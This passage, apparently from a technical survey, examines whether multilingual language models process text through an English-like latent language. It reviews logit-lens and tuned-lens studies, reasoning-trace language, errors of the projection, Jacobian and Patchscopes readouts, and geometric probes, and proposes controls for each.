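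It is less clear whether each language's share of the training data matters or its total amount. According to the figures in the 2024 preprint from Zhong and colleagues, Swallow and LLM-jp were trained on fairly similar amounts of Japanese, about 92 billion and 150 billion tokens. But Swallow, including its Llama-2 stage, was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens of English, twelve times as many as LLM-jp. The stronger presence of English in Swallow's hidden layers could come from that larger amount, from its larger share, or from English coming first in training.

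Changing the mix of training data doesn't always remove the English phase. *OpenSeal* (2026) tracked Chinese cloze answers during the training of two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained only on parallel text (text paired with its translation) and the other on multilingual text. Both had a clear English phase around layer 24. In deeper layers, Chinese gradually took over, but in the parallel-text model it overtook English only late in training.

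The tokenizer's effect is the hardest to isolate, because none of these comparisons changes the tokenizer alone. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text with different vocabularies.

Model size seems to matter least for whether a pivot appears. All three sizes of Llama-2 go through English, and romanised fragments appear in both the smaller and larger versions of Llama-3.1 and Aya-Expanse.

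## Ordinary sentences and reasoning traces

Most of the readings so far come from prompts with a one-word answer, usually a noun. An ordinary sentence has no single correct continuation. After the French "Il a vu un" ("He saw a"), a model could write "chat" ("cat"), "film" or many other words, so there is no single English word whose probability one can track across the layers. If a middle layer decodes to "dog" and the model then writes "chat", "dog" may just be a different continuation that the model did not output.

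One solution is to let the model write first and then search its layers for English equivalents of the words it wrote. But it isn't obvious where to search, because a French or German word often takes several tokens, and its English equivalent could appear before the first token or partway through. Hidden states also carry information about earlier words, and perhaps about later ones. A wide search is more likely to find the equivalent, but it also picks up English words that are there for other reasons.

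### How often the English equivalent appears

In a study presented at an ICLR 2025 workshop, Schut and colleagues ran this search in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each model generated 720 sentences from open-ended prompts. Given "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), Llama-3.1-70B wrote about the water, the lake and the sun. The lens showed English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but not for "du" or "le".

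They say that a word is routed through English if its English equivalent appears among the decoded tokens. These are the percentages of generated words that met this criterion:

| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

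OpenAI's GPT-4o did the matching. It received the word, its context and a list of decoded English words and fragments, chose the closest entry and graded the similarity from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as a match. Tense didn't matter, and part of a suitable phrase was enough, so "turned" matched Dutch "bleek" ("turned out"). Schut and colleagues chose this method because translation software often gave only one translation per word. They checked 100 samples by hand but don't report an error rate.

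### What chance would produce

Under this rule, each word has many chances to match. The five sample lists in GPT-4o's instructions have 11 to 14 entries each. If each entry on a list of 12 had a 2 percent chance of matching by accident, 22 percent of words would match without any routing. With a 5 percent chance per entry, 46 percent would match. The real accident rate per entry is unknown and may be below 2 percent.

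Some entries match other words in the sentence, so they aren't random either. The sample list for Dutch "vrienden" ("friends") includes "weekend" and "her", and the sentence contains "weekend" and "haar" ("her"). In a sentence about a lake, "water" could therefore appear at several positions, regardless of which word the model is about to write.

Other decoded words are unrelated to the sentence. While Llama-3.1-70B wrote in Dutch about a woman shopping with her friends, the lens showed Dutch vulgarities. Schut and colleagues suggest that safety training, which for this model didn't cover Dutch, may explain why such words are more frequent in Dutch.

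Three controls would help to interpret the percentages:

- Matching each word against a list from an unrelated sentence would give the accident rate.
- Using a list from elsewhere in the same sentence would show how much of the match comes from the topic.
- Searching for a third language, such as German equivalents while the model writes Dutch, would show whether English is special.

Schut and colleagues report none of these. Trinley and colleagues score 13 languages side by side, but they use prompts with known answers. The table therefore shows that English equivalents are often present, but not how much more often they appear than chance would predict, or than equivalents in another language do.

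In their bar chart, Schut and colleagues shade the matches from words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English. The shading may leave out some German cases. Their word-list comparison finds no overlap between German and English, apparently because German capitalises nouns such as "Hand" and "Taxi". Mandarin shares no spellings with English, yet its match rates in Gemma and Mixtral are still about 70 percent, so shared spelling can't explain most of the matches in those two models.

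### Why the models differ

Schut and colleagues suggest that models with more multilingual training route less through English. This fits the averages for Aya, which supports all four languages, and Gemma, whose developers list only English. It fits less well within Llama-3.1, where the English rate is slightly higher for French and German, which Meta officially supports, than for Dutch and Mandarin, which it doesn't. Mixtral also has a higher English rate than Llama for French and German, although both models support them.

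They also suggest that smaller models route more through English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya is a counterexample, since it has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B but the lowest average.

Tokenization might explain part of the difference. The Mandarin words in the dataset average 3.52 tokens in Mixtral and 1.47 in Aya. If the search covers every token of a word, Mixtral has more than twice as many positions where an English equivalent could appear. But Gemma averages only 1.41 tokens per Mandarin word and has the highest Mandarin rate, so tokenization isn't the main cause in every model. Comparing only words with the same number of tokens would remove the difference in token counts.

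### Nouns, verbs and grammatical words

Schut and colleagues used the language software spaCy to sort words by class. Nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the decoded tokens, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. Tests built around single nouns can't reveal this difference.

The split is some evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation. "And" and "the" are among the most common English words, so accidental matches should be frequent for them too. But the split doesn't rule out the topic effect, which would mainly produce nouns and verbs.

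Schut and colleagues conclude that models process grammatical words in the language of the prompt. This seems too general for Gemma. If half the words in its sentences were grammatical, at least 40 percent of those would have to match to reach the 70 percent average, even if all the remaining words matched.

The articles may also fail to match because choosing between French "le" and "la" requires some information about the noun that follows. The middle layers might therefore decode to "sun" just before the model writes "le", which would count as no match for the article even though the layer looks English. Checking each article's position for the English equivalent of the next noun would test this. Some grammatical words are also hard to match because English has no single equivalent, as with French "du" ("of the").

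### Words that appear early

In another example, Llama-3.1-70B continued the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"). The lens showed "growing" several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", which also means "grow". Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan upcoming words in English.

But "telen" in the prompt already means "grow", so "growing" could equally come from that word. Generating many continuations of the same prompt would help decide between the two explanations. If "growing" appears just as often when the model doesn't go on to write "kweken", it isn't a sign of planning.

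Schut and colleagues think their conclusion may differ from Wendler and colleagues' because open-ended writing is a different task from choosing one correct token. Schut and colleagues also base their case for an English-centred space on steering and on mixing hidden states from two languages.

### The language of a written reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. Readers can see which language the trace is in, but the model also has hidden states at every layer for each token of the trace, and their latent language may be different. For example, the middle layers could decode to English while the model writes in Japanese. Even an English trace doesn't prove that the middle layers decode to English.

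*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) notes that reasoning traces often shift towards English when nothing constrains their language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a comparison across 18 languages in which general-purpose models kept to the input language over 95 percent of the time. Reasoning models kept to it much less often, especially in their traces.

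Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning traces short and inserted errors into them, and found that models relied on the traces more in some languages than in others. So neither the trace nor the lens fully records how a model reached its answer.

### Japanese traces

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Yuu Jinnai of the Japanese company CyberAgent compares three related models with 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow is Qwen-3 with further training, mainly on Japanese. CAT-Thinking is Swallow with more training that rewarded reasoning traces in Japanese.

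A trace counted as Japanese if it contained at least one hiragana character. Chinese doesn't use hiragana, a Japanese script, so this test separates the two languages, but a single quoted Japanese word can be enough to pass it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all of CAT-Thinking's traces passed, whether the questions were in Japanese or English. When the questions were in Japanese, 73 percent of Swallow's traces and 34 percent of Qwen-3's passed, but neither model had any passing traces when the questions were in English.

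The lens readings cover only the first token of the trace. Jinnai compared English with non-English tokens among the top five at each layer, using 50 prompts per task, or 30 for the mathematics competition AIME 2026. On the English GPQA questions, Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. Those two models had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. The next table gives CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens minus Swallow's, and includes the programming test HumanEval.

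| Task | Middle layers (40–70% depth) | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, English | −0.098 | +0.435 |
| GPQA, Japanese | −0.053 | +0.569 |
| AIME 2026 | +0.021 | +0.341 |
| HumanEval | +0.033 | +0.553 |

Jinnai concludes that Japanese traces aren't a surface effect and that the change begins in relatively shallow layers. But the comparison with Swallow suggests that, by this measure, the extra training changed mainly the last layers. CAT-Thinking's middle layers are at least as English as Swallow's on GPQA, and only slightly less English on the other two tasks.

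The measure labeled "Japanese-token preference" in the study's plots also counts Chinese tokens. In the early layers, it may mostly reflect how many non-English tokens the vocabulary contains. Jinnai treats the readings as only suggestive.

Reading only the first token is a more serious limitation. In CAT-Thinking, 84.8 percent of traces begin with a question about whether it may solve the problem, and on GPQA and AIME almost all of them do. The lens is therefore mostly applied to the start of a stock phrase, before any science or mathematics. The late difference is just as large on HumanEval, where only 31 percent of traces begin this way, so this phrase alone probably doesn't cause it. Even so, the experiment tests how the model selects the language of its opening and doesn't show which language its layers resemble while it solves the problem.

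### Readings further into the trace

Liu and colleagues looked beyond the first token in three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, using mathematics problems in 11 languages. A short prefix made each model write its trace in the language of the problem. They then cut the trace at various points, prompted the model for the answer and used the lens to track the rank of the correct number at each layer.

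The rank curves looked much the same in every language. But a number such as 277 is written the same way in all 11 languages, so the curves show when the answer becomes likely, not which language the hidden layers resemble. The curves are also less specific because the study tracks only the number's first token. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so for 277 this is just "2". Liu and colleagues instead base their claim of an English-centred pathway on the similarity between hidden states in English and in other languages.

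Their truncation results show that a written trace isn't always necessary. On school-level problems in English, French and Chinese, the models gave the right answer about 20 percent of the time with no trace at all. Some of these answers came from memory. When the researchers changed a number in problems that a model could solve without a trace, at least one of its ten attempts still gave the old answer in roughly 30 percent of cases. On competition problems, the models rarely found the answer before writing it in the trace.

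Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared hidden states directly, without the lens. They gave Qwen3-8B English questions, had it write reasoning traces in 15 languages and averaged the hidden states over each language's traces. The averages formed separate regions at every layer shown, including the middle ones. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were closer to English than Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were.

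Some information about the written language therefore persists in layers that might look English through the lens. This doesn't show that the model reasons in that language, because each hidden state also carries information about the current input token, which differs between languages. Averaging over thousands of tokens can also make a small but consistent difference visible.

The language of the trace still affected the answers. Xu and Zhang gave the models open-ended questions and required every final answer to be in English. The share of distinct answers from Qwen3-8B was 29 percent with English traces and averaged 36 percent with traces in other languages. Even if the model's middle layers decoded to English in both cases, the written language would affect the answer, because the trace is part of the model's input as it continues.

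Researchers could test latent language in reasoning more closely by making a model write traces in several languages and applying the lens before every noun and verb. They could then compare the lens's scores for each word's English equivalent with its scores for the equivalent in a third language and for words from unrelated traces. Arithmetic steps would need separate treatment, because digits and symbols don't belong to any one language.

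## Errors of the projection, and lenses that are trained to correct them

Every reading so far uses an output step that was trained only on last-layer states, so applying it to earlier states can cause several kinds of error. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Nora Belrose and colleagues, 2023, later revised) measures these errors most systematically. It tests models from 2023 or earlier and measures how well the lens predicts general text, so we have to infer how each error affects a language reading. Bayazit and colleagues compare raw and corrected readings on newer multilingual models, but they measure only the errors' combined effect.

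### Early states in other coordinates

The logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it meant the same thing in the last one. Belrose and colleagues tested this assumption in Pythia 12B, an open research model, by comparing how the dimensions of the hidden states vary together at each pair of layers. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their patterns were, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. The researchers call this representational drift. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

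A related problem is that the lens replaces the sum of the later layers' updates with zero, while the average of that sum may be far from zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model can come to depend on it, and a state without it is unlike those the output step normally receives. In the Swallow experiment of Zhong and colleagues, adding an average update turned English readings into Japanese ones, which suggests that such a vector can affect the language of a reading.

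Drift alone is unlikely to produce the word "flower". A misread state could decode to any of 32,000 tokens, so misreading would be unlikely to give the correct English translation so often. Drift could more plausibly hide a language, for example if a middle layer represents 花 in directions that the output step decodes as something else.

Nostalgebraist tried to make the lens work on GPT-Neo by keeping the model's last layer in the readout, which helped only partly. This method does not suit language studies well, because Llama-2 switches to the target language in its last layers, so the readout would include part of the switch.

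Interpreting only the layers where the lens works is safer. *The Latin Substrate* restricts its romanisation counts to the last ten layers because coherent romanised words appeared there in example plots. However, choosing layers because they show the expected effect can exaggerate that effect. A fairer criterion is how well the lens output at each layer predicts ordinary text in each language, measured on separate texts.

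### Input tokens in the readout

BLOOM is an open model trained on 46 languages. In more than half of its layers, the lens's top token was often the input token instead of a plausible next one, and the same happened in a small OPT model from Meta. A hidden state starts out as the vector for its input token. Both models use the same matrix for the input vectors and the unembedding rows, so a state that has changed little still lines up with its own token's row. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and the lens rarely decodes its states to the input token.

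In a translation prompt that ends with an opening quotation mark, an echo of the input would be harmless, because the mark belongs to no language and would only take probability away from all the candidates. In ordinary text, the input token is usually part of a word in the prompt's language, so an echo would look like evidence that the model works in that language. This matters for readings from the middle of a prompt, such as the open-ended ones by Bayazit and colleagues.

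One can check for this by recording how often the top token at each layer equals the input token. If the two often match, the language scores should be recomputed without the matching positions.

### A standing preference for some tokens

The lens may also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the lens underestimated the probability of tokens the model produces by a factor of 16 to 32, on a geometric average. The final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

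The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether the projection's errors favor English tokens. They could, for example, if English tokens have longer rows in the unembedding matrix, because a longer row raises a token's logit when the hidden state already points towards it.

*Language Confusion Gate* (2025), a study of models that slip into the wrong language, reports that tokens from well-resourced languages have longer rows. The effect could be large. For example, two tokens might both have a cosine of 0.15 to the hidden state, but one has a row of average length and the other a row 10 percent longer. With the lengths given earlier for the largest Llama-2, the second token would be about eight times as probable.

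The study examined final outputs, so it doesn't establish that row length favours English in the middle layers. It also notes that row length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, because both have long rows. The relation seems to be reversed in GPT-2, where *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer rows.

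The analyst therefore has to measure the length of each answer word's row in the unembedding matrix of the model under study. Dividing each logit by its row's length gives a second ranking. If English leads only in the ranking by raw logits, its lead depends on row length. The model doesn't do this division itself, so the second ranking is a diagnostic and shouldn't replace the first.

A more general remedy is to measure each word against its own baseline at the same layer:

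$$\Delta_j(w) = \log P_j(w \mid \text{prompt}) - \text{average of } \log P_j(w \mid \text{unrelated prompts})$$

Suppose "flower" has a probability of 0.40 on the "fleur" prompt and typically 0.02 on unrelated prompts, while 花 has 0.004 and 0.0001. On the "fleur" prompt, "flower" is 100 times as likely as 花. But the prompt has made "flower" 20 times as likely as usual and 花 40 times as likely as usual, so the evidence for the Chinese word is stronger.

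Each layer needs its own baseline. In Qian and Scherrer's readings of Gemma translating from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rises from about 0.01 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. A preference for these words could produce this curve only if it varied from layer to layer. Running unrelated prompts through the same layers would show how much of the peak depends on the task.

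### A few very large dimensions

Some dimensions of the hidden state have much larger values than the rest, and these dimensions differ between layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the hidden states from that layer on.

A very large value in one dimension can weaken the effect of all the others on the lens's output. Suppose a state has 4,096 dimensions, with one value of 200 and the others around 1. The root mean square is then about 3.3 instead of 1, so normalisation shrinks the other values by a factor of 3.3. If those dimensions gave "flower" a logit 3 points above that of 花, the gap falls to 0.9, and "flower" becomes 2.5 times as probable as 花 instead of 20 times.

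The large dimension is still about 61 after normalisation. If the row for "flower" is 0.05 higher in that dimension than the row for 花, this adds about 3 points to the gap, whatever the prompt. Both calculations ignore the gain, and a small gain in that dimension would weaken the second effect but not the first. A dimension like this could favour one language throughout, but only if the two languages' rows differ systematically in it, which can be checked directly in the unembedding matrix.

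One can also replace each of the largest dimensions with its average value at that layer and decode the state again. If a different language then leads, the original reading depended on those dimensions. The replacement should affect only the readout, because removing such a dimension from the running model can badly damage its predictions.

### Information that only later layers use

The token energy of Llama-2 suggests that hidden states also contain information in directions that hardly affect the logits, possibly including the instruction to answer in Chinese. If so, a reading of "flower" is accurate but describes only part of the hidden state.

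No correction to the probabilities can recover this information, but a positive control can show whether the lens would have detected it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used one in a study of behaviours trained into a model. The lens showed no trace of one behaviour, involving poison and fish, in a vector from neutral prompts. The researchers then decoded a second vector, constructed to contain the behaviour. Ten of its top 100 tokens at layer 32 were about poison or fish, so the lens could detect this content when it was present.

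For language, one could average the hidden states of prompts that ask for Chinese, subtract the average for matched prompts that ask for French, and decode the difference at each layer. If the difference doesn't decode to Chinese tokens at layer 50, then the absence of Chinese in an ordinary logit lens reading at that layer is very little evidence that the hidden states don't encode Chinese.

### The tuned lens

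Belrose and colleagues tried to correct drift and the missing average update by training a small addition to the lens for each layer. The tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_j$ and adds a vector $b_j$ before the usual output step:

$$P_j^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)\big)$$

The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector stands in for what later layers add on average. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts $A_j$ and $b_j$ to minimise the average difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between this distribution and the model's final one, *P*:

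$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{P_j^{\text{tuned}}(t)}\right]$$

The training target is the model's own prediction, even when the text continues differently. Each matrix starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of corrections took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight graphics processors.

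The tuned lens had a much smaller consistent bias toward certain tokens than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth, including in BLOOM. But BLOOM had no public validation set, so the researchers fitted and tested its lens on the Pile, a mostly English text collection. The result shows that the logit lens fails on a multilingual model, but it provides little evidence of how well the tuned lens works on BLOOM's languages other than English.

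"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the paper identifies the directions that most affect the lens's prediction and removes them one at a time from the model's hidden states. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely mainly on irrelevant features, but the test measures effects on the final prediction, not whether the lens preserves the model's intermediate steps.

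A tuned lens trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of that model. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself. A lens trained on Llama-2 may not work as well on Swallow, because Swallow has a new vocabulary and 100 billion tokens of further training.

Newer models show some of the same problems. Bayazit and colleagues found the raw lens's output hard to interpret for some of the models they tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that takes two steps to answer, the logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments in roughly the first 58 percent of the layers.

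The same comparison raises a doubt about tuned lenses. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and when the researchers removed the added vector, the lens's readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. The improvement in these layers therefore came from the added vector, which does not depend on the current text.

In a language study, that constant would reflect the languages of the fitting text. Bayazit and colleagues fitted their tuned lenses on equal amounts of text in 27 languages, so English made up at most 4 percent. If their lenses behave like the one for Sonnet 4.5, a low English score in the early layers could come from this mixture alone. *Sparse Readout Prism* found a related effect when its English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses often gave different scripts for the same hidden states.

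### Does training remove the English phase?

Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because its training would, in their words, "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so if a middle-layer state corresponds to English and the answer is Chinese, the lens should learn to turn the English into Chinese.

A fixed matrix can do this, even though the same matrix has to work for prompts with English answers, if the state also encodes which language to answer in. In an invented example, the state is (1.3, 0.2, 1), where the third number is 1 for a Chinese answer and 0 for an English one. The rows are (2, 0, 0) for "flower" and (1, 2, 0) for 花. Leaving normalisation aside, the raw logits are 2.6 for "flower" and 1.7 for 花, so the reading is English.

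Suppose the tuned lens's matrix adds the third number to the second. The state becomes (1.3, 1.2, 1), and the logits are 2.6 for "flower" and 3.7 for 花. On prompts with English answers, the third number is 0, so the matrix changes nothing. The same matrix therefore gives the correct final language for both kinds of prompt.

The state contains enough information to choose 花, so the tuned reading isn't wrong. But the lens's matrix has combined the concept with the requested language, which the model itself may not do until several layers later. As a result, a real English phase would be missing from the plot.

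The results for Sonnet 4.5 fit this objection. When the model had to give the Chinese antonym of 小 ("small"), the logit lens showed words for "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the answer 大. The tuned lens went straight to the answer and showed "big" only at lower ranks in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as skipping ahead, and also found it on prompts unrelated to translation.

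However, the raw lens may create the English phase. In the invented example, "flower" leads only because the raw lens ignores the third number. A constant bias toward English tokens could produce the same lead, and removing it with the tuned lens would then be correct. Bayazit and colleagues found less English with tuned lenses than with raw ones, but that result is expected under both accounts. They point out that there is no ground truth for judging which probe is correct.

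The two lenses measure different things, so neither is a neutral reference. The logit lens gives the prediction that the output step would make from a hidden state alone. The tuned lens gives the best prediction of the final output that one linear map can make from that state, given the text used for fitting. If both show English, the reading is more reliable, because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output and is therefore pushed to remove English that doesn't appear there. If only the logit lens shows English, both accounts remain possible.

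Fitting a tuned lens only on English text could help show whether the raw lens creates the English phase. Nothing in that training would teach the lens to turn English into Chinese. If it also showed no English phase on prompts with Chinese answers, the raw lens probably created the phase. If it did show one, the result would be inconclusive, because fitting on English text favours English.

### The Jacobian lens

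Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens whose fitting doesn't reward matching the model's output. The Jacobian lens starts from a different question: if one changed the hidden state slightly, how would the model's last-layer states change, at this position and at all later ones? A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes these changes for one prompt. Averaging over positions and prompts gives one matrix per layer:

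$$J_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(m)}_{i'}}{\partial h^{(j)}_{i}}\right]_{i' \geq i}, \qquad P_j^{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_j h^{(j)})\big)$$

Setting $J_j$ to the identity gives the logit lens. The researchers averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but as few as ten sequences were enough to beat the other lenses on their tests.

A word ranks high in this readout if the state tends to make the model say it, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the readout mathematically as an expectation over future readouts. The Jacobian lens is less suitable for finding exactly when the next word changes language, because a high-ranking token may belong to a word later in the sentence.

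The tests used six sets of prompts, one of them multilingual, that require an unstated intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered the expected concepts most reliably in every set, and did substantially better than the logit lens on the multilingual one. The tuned lens came last. On the antonym prompt, the Jacobian lens showed much the same sequence as the logit lens, but the word "Chinese" also appeared one layer earlier.

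If the expected intermediates in the multilingual set are English words, as in this example, the test assumes part of what a language study is meant to find out, and a lens that favours English would score well. An intervention provides better evidence for the English words. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). So the directions affect the answer, although each may represent a concept that the lens merely labels in English.

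The averaging could produce such labels. Suppose a direction stands for "big" in any language. Strengthening it makes "big" more likely in an English text and 大 more likely in a Chinese one. If nine-tenths of the texts used for the average are English, the direction will decode mostly to "big". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the general point that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Computing one average from English text and another from Chinese text, then comparing their readings of the same states, would test whether the averaging has this effect on the labels.

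The readout also has only one direction per vocabulary token, which favours languages whose words are single tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens recovers far fewer concepts when the word takes several tokens. For their alternative, the template lens, they collect passages in which a given word comes next, average the hidden states just before it, and compare them with the averages for other words. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, so it could allow a fairer comparison between "flower" and its Hindi equivalent. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

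The readout also leaves out information about language that the model uses. In another experiment, the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. Replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the passage's language. When asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. The model therefore doesn't depend on the direction that the lens labels "Spanish" to keep writing in Spanish.

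Anthropic ran these experiments on its own closed models, so outsiders can't repeat them on those models, but it has published code that works on open models. Others have begun to use the method in language research. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies it to directions in the hidden states instead of individual states, and ranks the tokens that each direction makes the model more or less disposed to output.

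### Decoding a state through another prompt

Patchscopes is a family of methods that use the model itself as the decoder. The analyst copies a hidden state into a different prompt, designed to make the model put the state's content into words. For example, the second prompt might repeat several unrelated words and end with a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder's hidden state, and the model continues the text. If the analyst inserts the state at the layer it came from, the model's own later layers process it, so drift is less of a problem than when a single matrix decodes the state.

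The second prompt influences the output language, which is a problem for language studies. If it consists of English words, a state that represents a flower in no particular language will probably come out as "flower". With a Chinese prompt, the same state may come out as 花. In their patching experiment, Saji and colleagues similarly inserted the states of a Hindi word into a prompt for Italian output. This is a sensible way to test whether two scripts carry the same meaning, but the Italian answer couldn't reveal a latent language.

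Anyone who uses Patchscopes to estimate a latent language should therefore repeat the readout with second prompts in several languages, such as English, Chinese and French. An English result is good evidence about the hidden state itself only if it persists with the Chinese and French prompts.

### Controls for a language reading

An empty context shows what the lens favours when there is nothing to translate. The best way to create one is to keep the prompt's layout and examples but replace the last source word with a blank. Feeding the model only its start token is less informative, because in Llama-2 the first position holds the unusually large vector involved in attention sinks. If "flower" scores as high with the blank as with "fleur", its score doesn't depend on the source word. If English words in general score high with the blank, the layout or the lens favours English.

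To check whether the middle layers favour the correct translation or just English words in general, the analyst scores the "fleur" prompt with English and Chinese words from other prompts, such as "mountain" and 山, leaving out any that occur in the examples. If the model really pivots through English, "flower" should rise well above "mountain". If both rise together, the middle layers favour English vocabulary but not the answer. Shuffling the whole word list many times gives the range of scores to expect by chance.

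Comparing English with an unrelated third language tests whether English is special. For translation from French into Chinese, the third language could be Finnish or Hindi, using words that take about as many tokens as the English ones. If the Finnish word for "flower" rises as far above its own baseline as the English word does, the hidden state looks more like a shared concept than English. The third language shouldn't be one that the model already favours. Chinese would be a bad choice for the Qwen-3 and Swallow models in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, because their readings contained many Chinese tokens.

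Random vectors of the same length as the hidden states show what the projection does to a state with no content. Length makes almost no difference to the logit lens, because the final normalisation removes it, but it matters for the tuned lens, where the added constant dominates the result if the vector is short. In the largest Llama-2, a random vector should decode to a distribution with an entropy of roughly 13 bits, assuming that the token rows point evenly in all directions and ignoring the gain. That is close to the 14 bits measured in the early layers and far from the 1 to 2 bits in the English phase, so random directions can't explain that phase.

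A random vector lacks the typical patterns of a real hidden state and its dimensions with large values, so this control is too easy to pass. A stricter version draws random vectors with the same average and variation across dimensions as the hidden states at that layer. If these also decode mainly to English, the English comes from the overall distribution of the layer's states and the output matrix, regardless of what the prompt is about.

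## Comparing the lens with a probe of hidden-state geometry

The logit lens and the trained lenses project a hidden state onto the vocabulary, so they can detect a language only through words that the model could write. A geometric probe instead compares the state with states recorded from texts in known languages. Bayazit and colleagues applied both kinds of probe to the same hidden states to find out how much of a latent-language result comes from the model and how much from the probe.

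### How the geometric probe works

The method comes from *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025). The analyst runs sentences in several languages through the model and stores the hidden states at every layer. For each layer, the analyst uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the states vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover 98 percent of the variance. The analyst then fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's states in this reduced space, with a mean $\mu_\ell$ for their centre and a covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ for their spread. Because the language of each text is known, fitting only requires calculating the mean and covariance for each language.

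Together the distributions form a Gaussian mixture with one component per language. If *z* is a new hidden state in the reduced space and all languages are equally likely in advance, the probability of language ℓ is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_\ell,\,\Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'}\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_{\ell'},\,\Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how the geometric probe can contradict the lens. The first dimension reflects the language of the text so far, and the second reflects the meaning "flower". States from French texts centre on (2, 1) and states from English texts on (0, 1), with a variance of 1 in each dimension. A French prompt produces the state (1.8, 1.2), which is much closer to the French centre, so the probe assigns a probability of 0.83 to French and 0.17 to English.

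The rows of the unembedding matrix are (0, 3) for "flower" and (0.5, 1) for "fleur". Without normalisation, their logits are 3.6 and 2.1. If these are the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.82. The state lies in the French cluster but the lens decodes it to an English word, and both calculations are correct.

### Little sign of a dominant language in two early models

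Shani and Basirat tested the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. For each of nine languages, they used 100 sentences from PUD, a collection of news and Wikipedia sentences translated into many languages. English made up about 30 percent of BLOOM's training text.

Their dominance score for a language is the average probability that its component receives from words in the other eight languages. If the models worked in English, English should score high in the middle layers, but its score never exceeded 0.10 in either model. Hindi had the highest scores, up to 0.20 in mGPT and 0.14 in BLOOM, and Shani and Basirat could not establish why. They conclude that the middle layers form a shared space without a dominant language.

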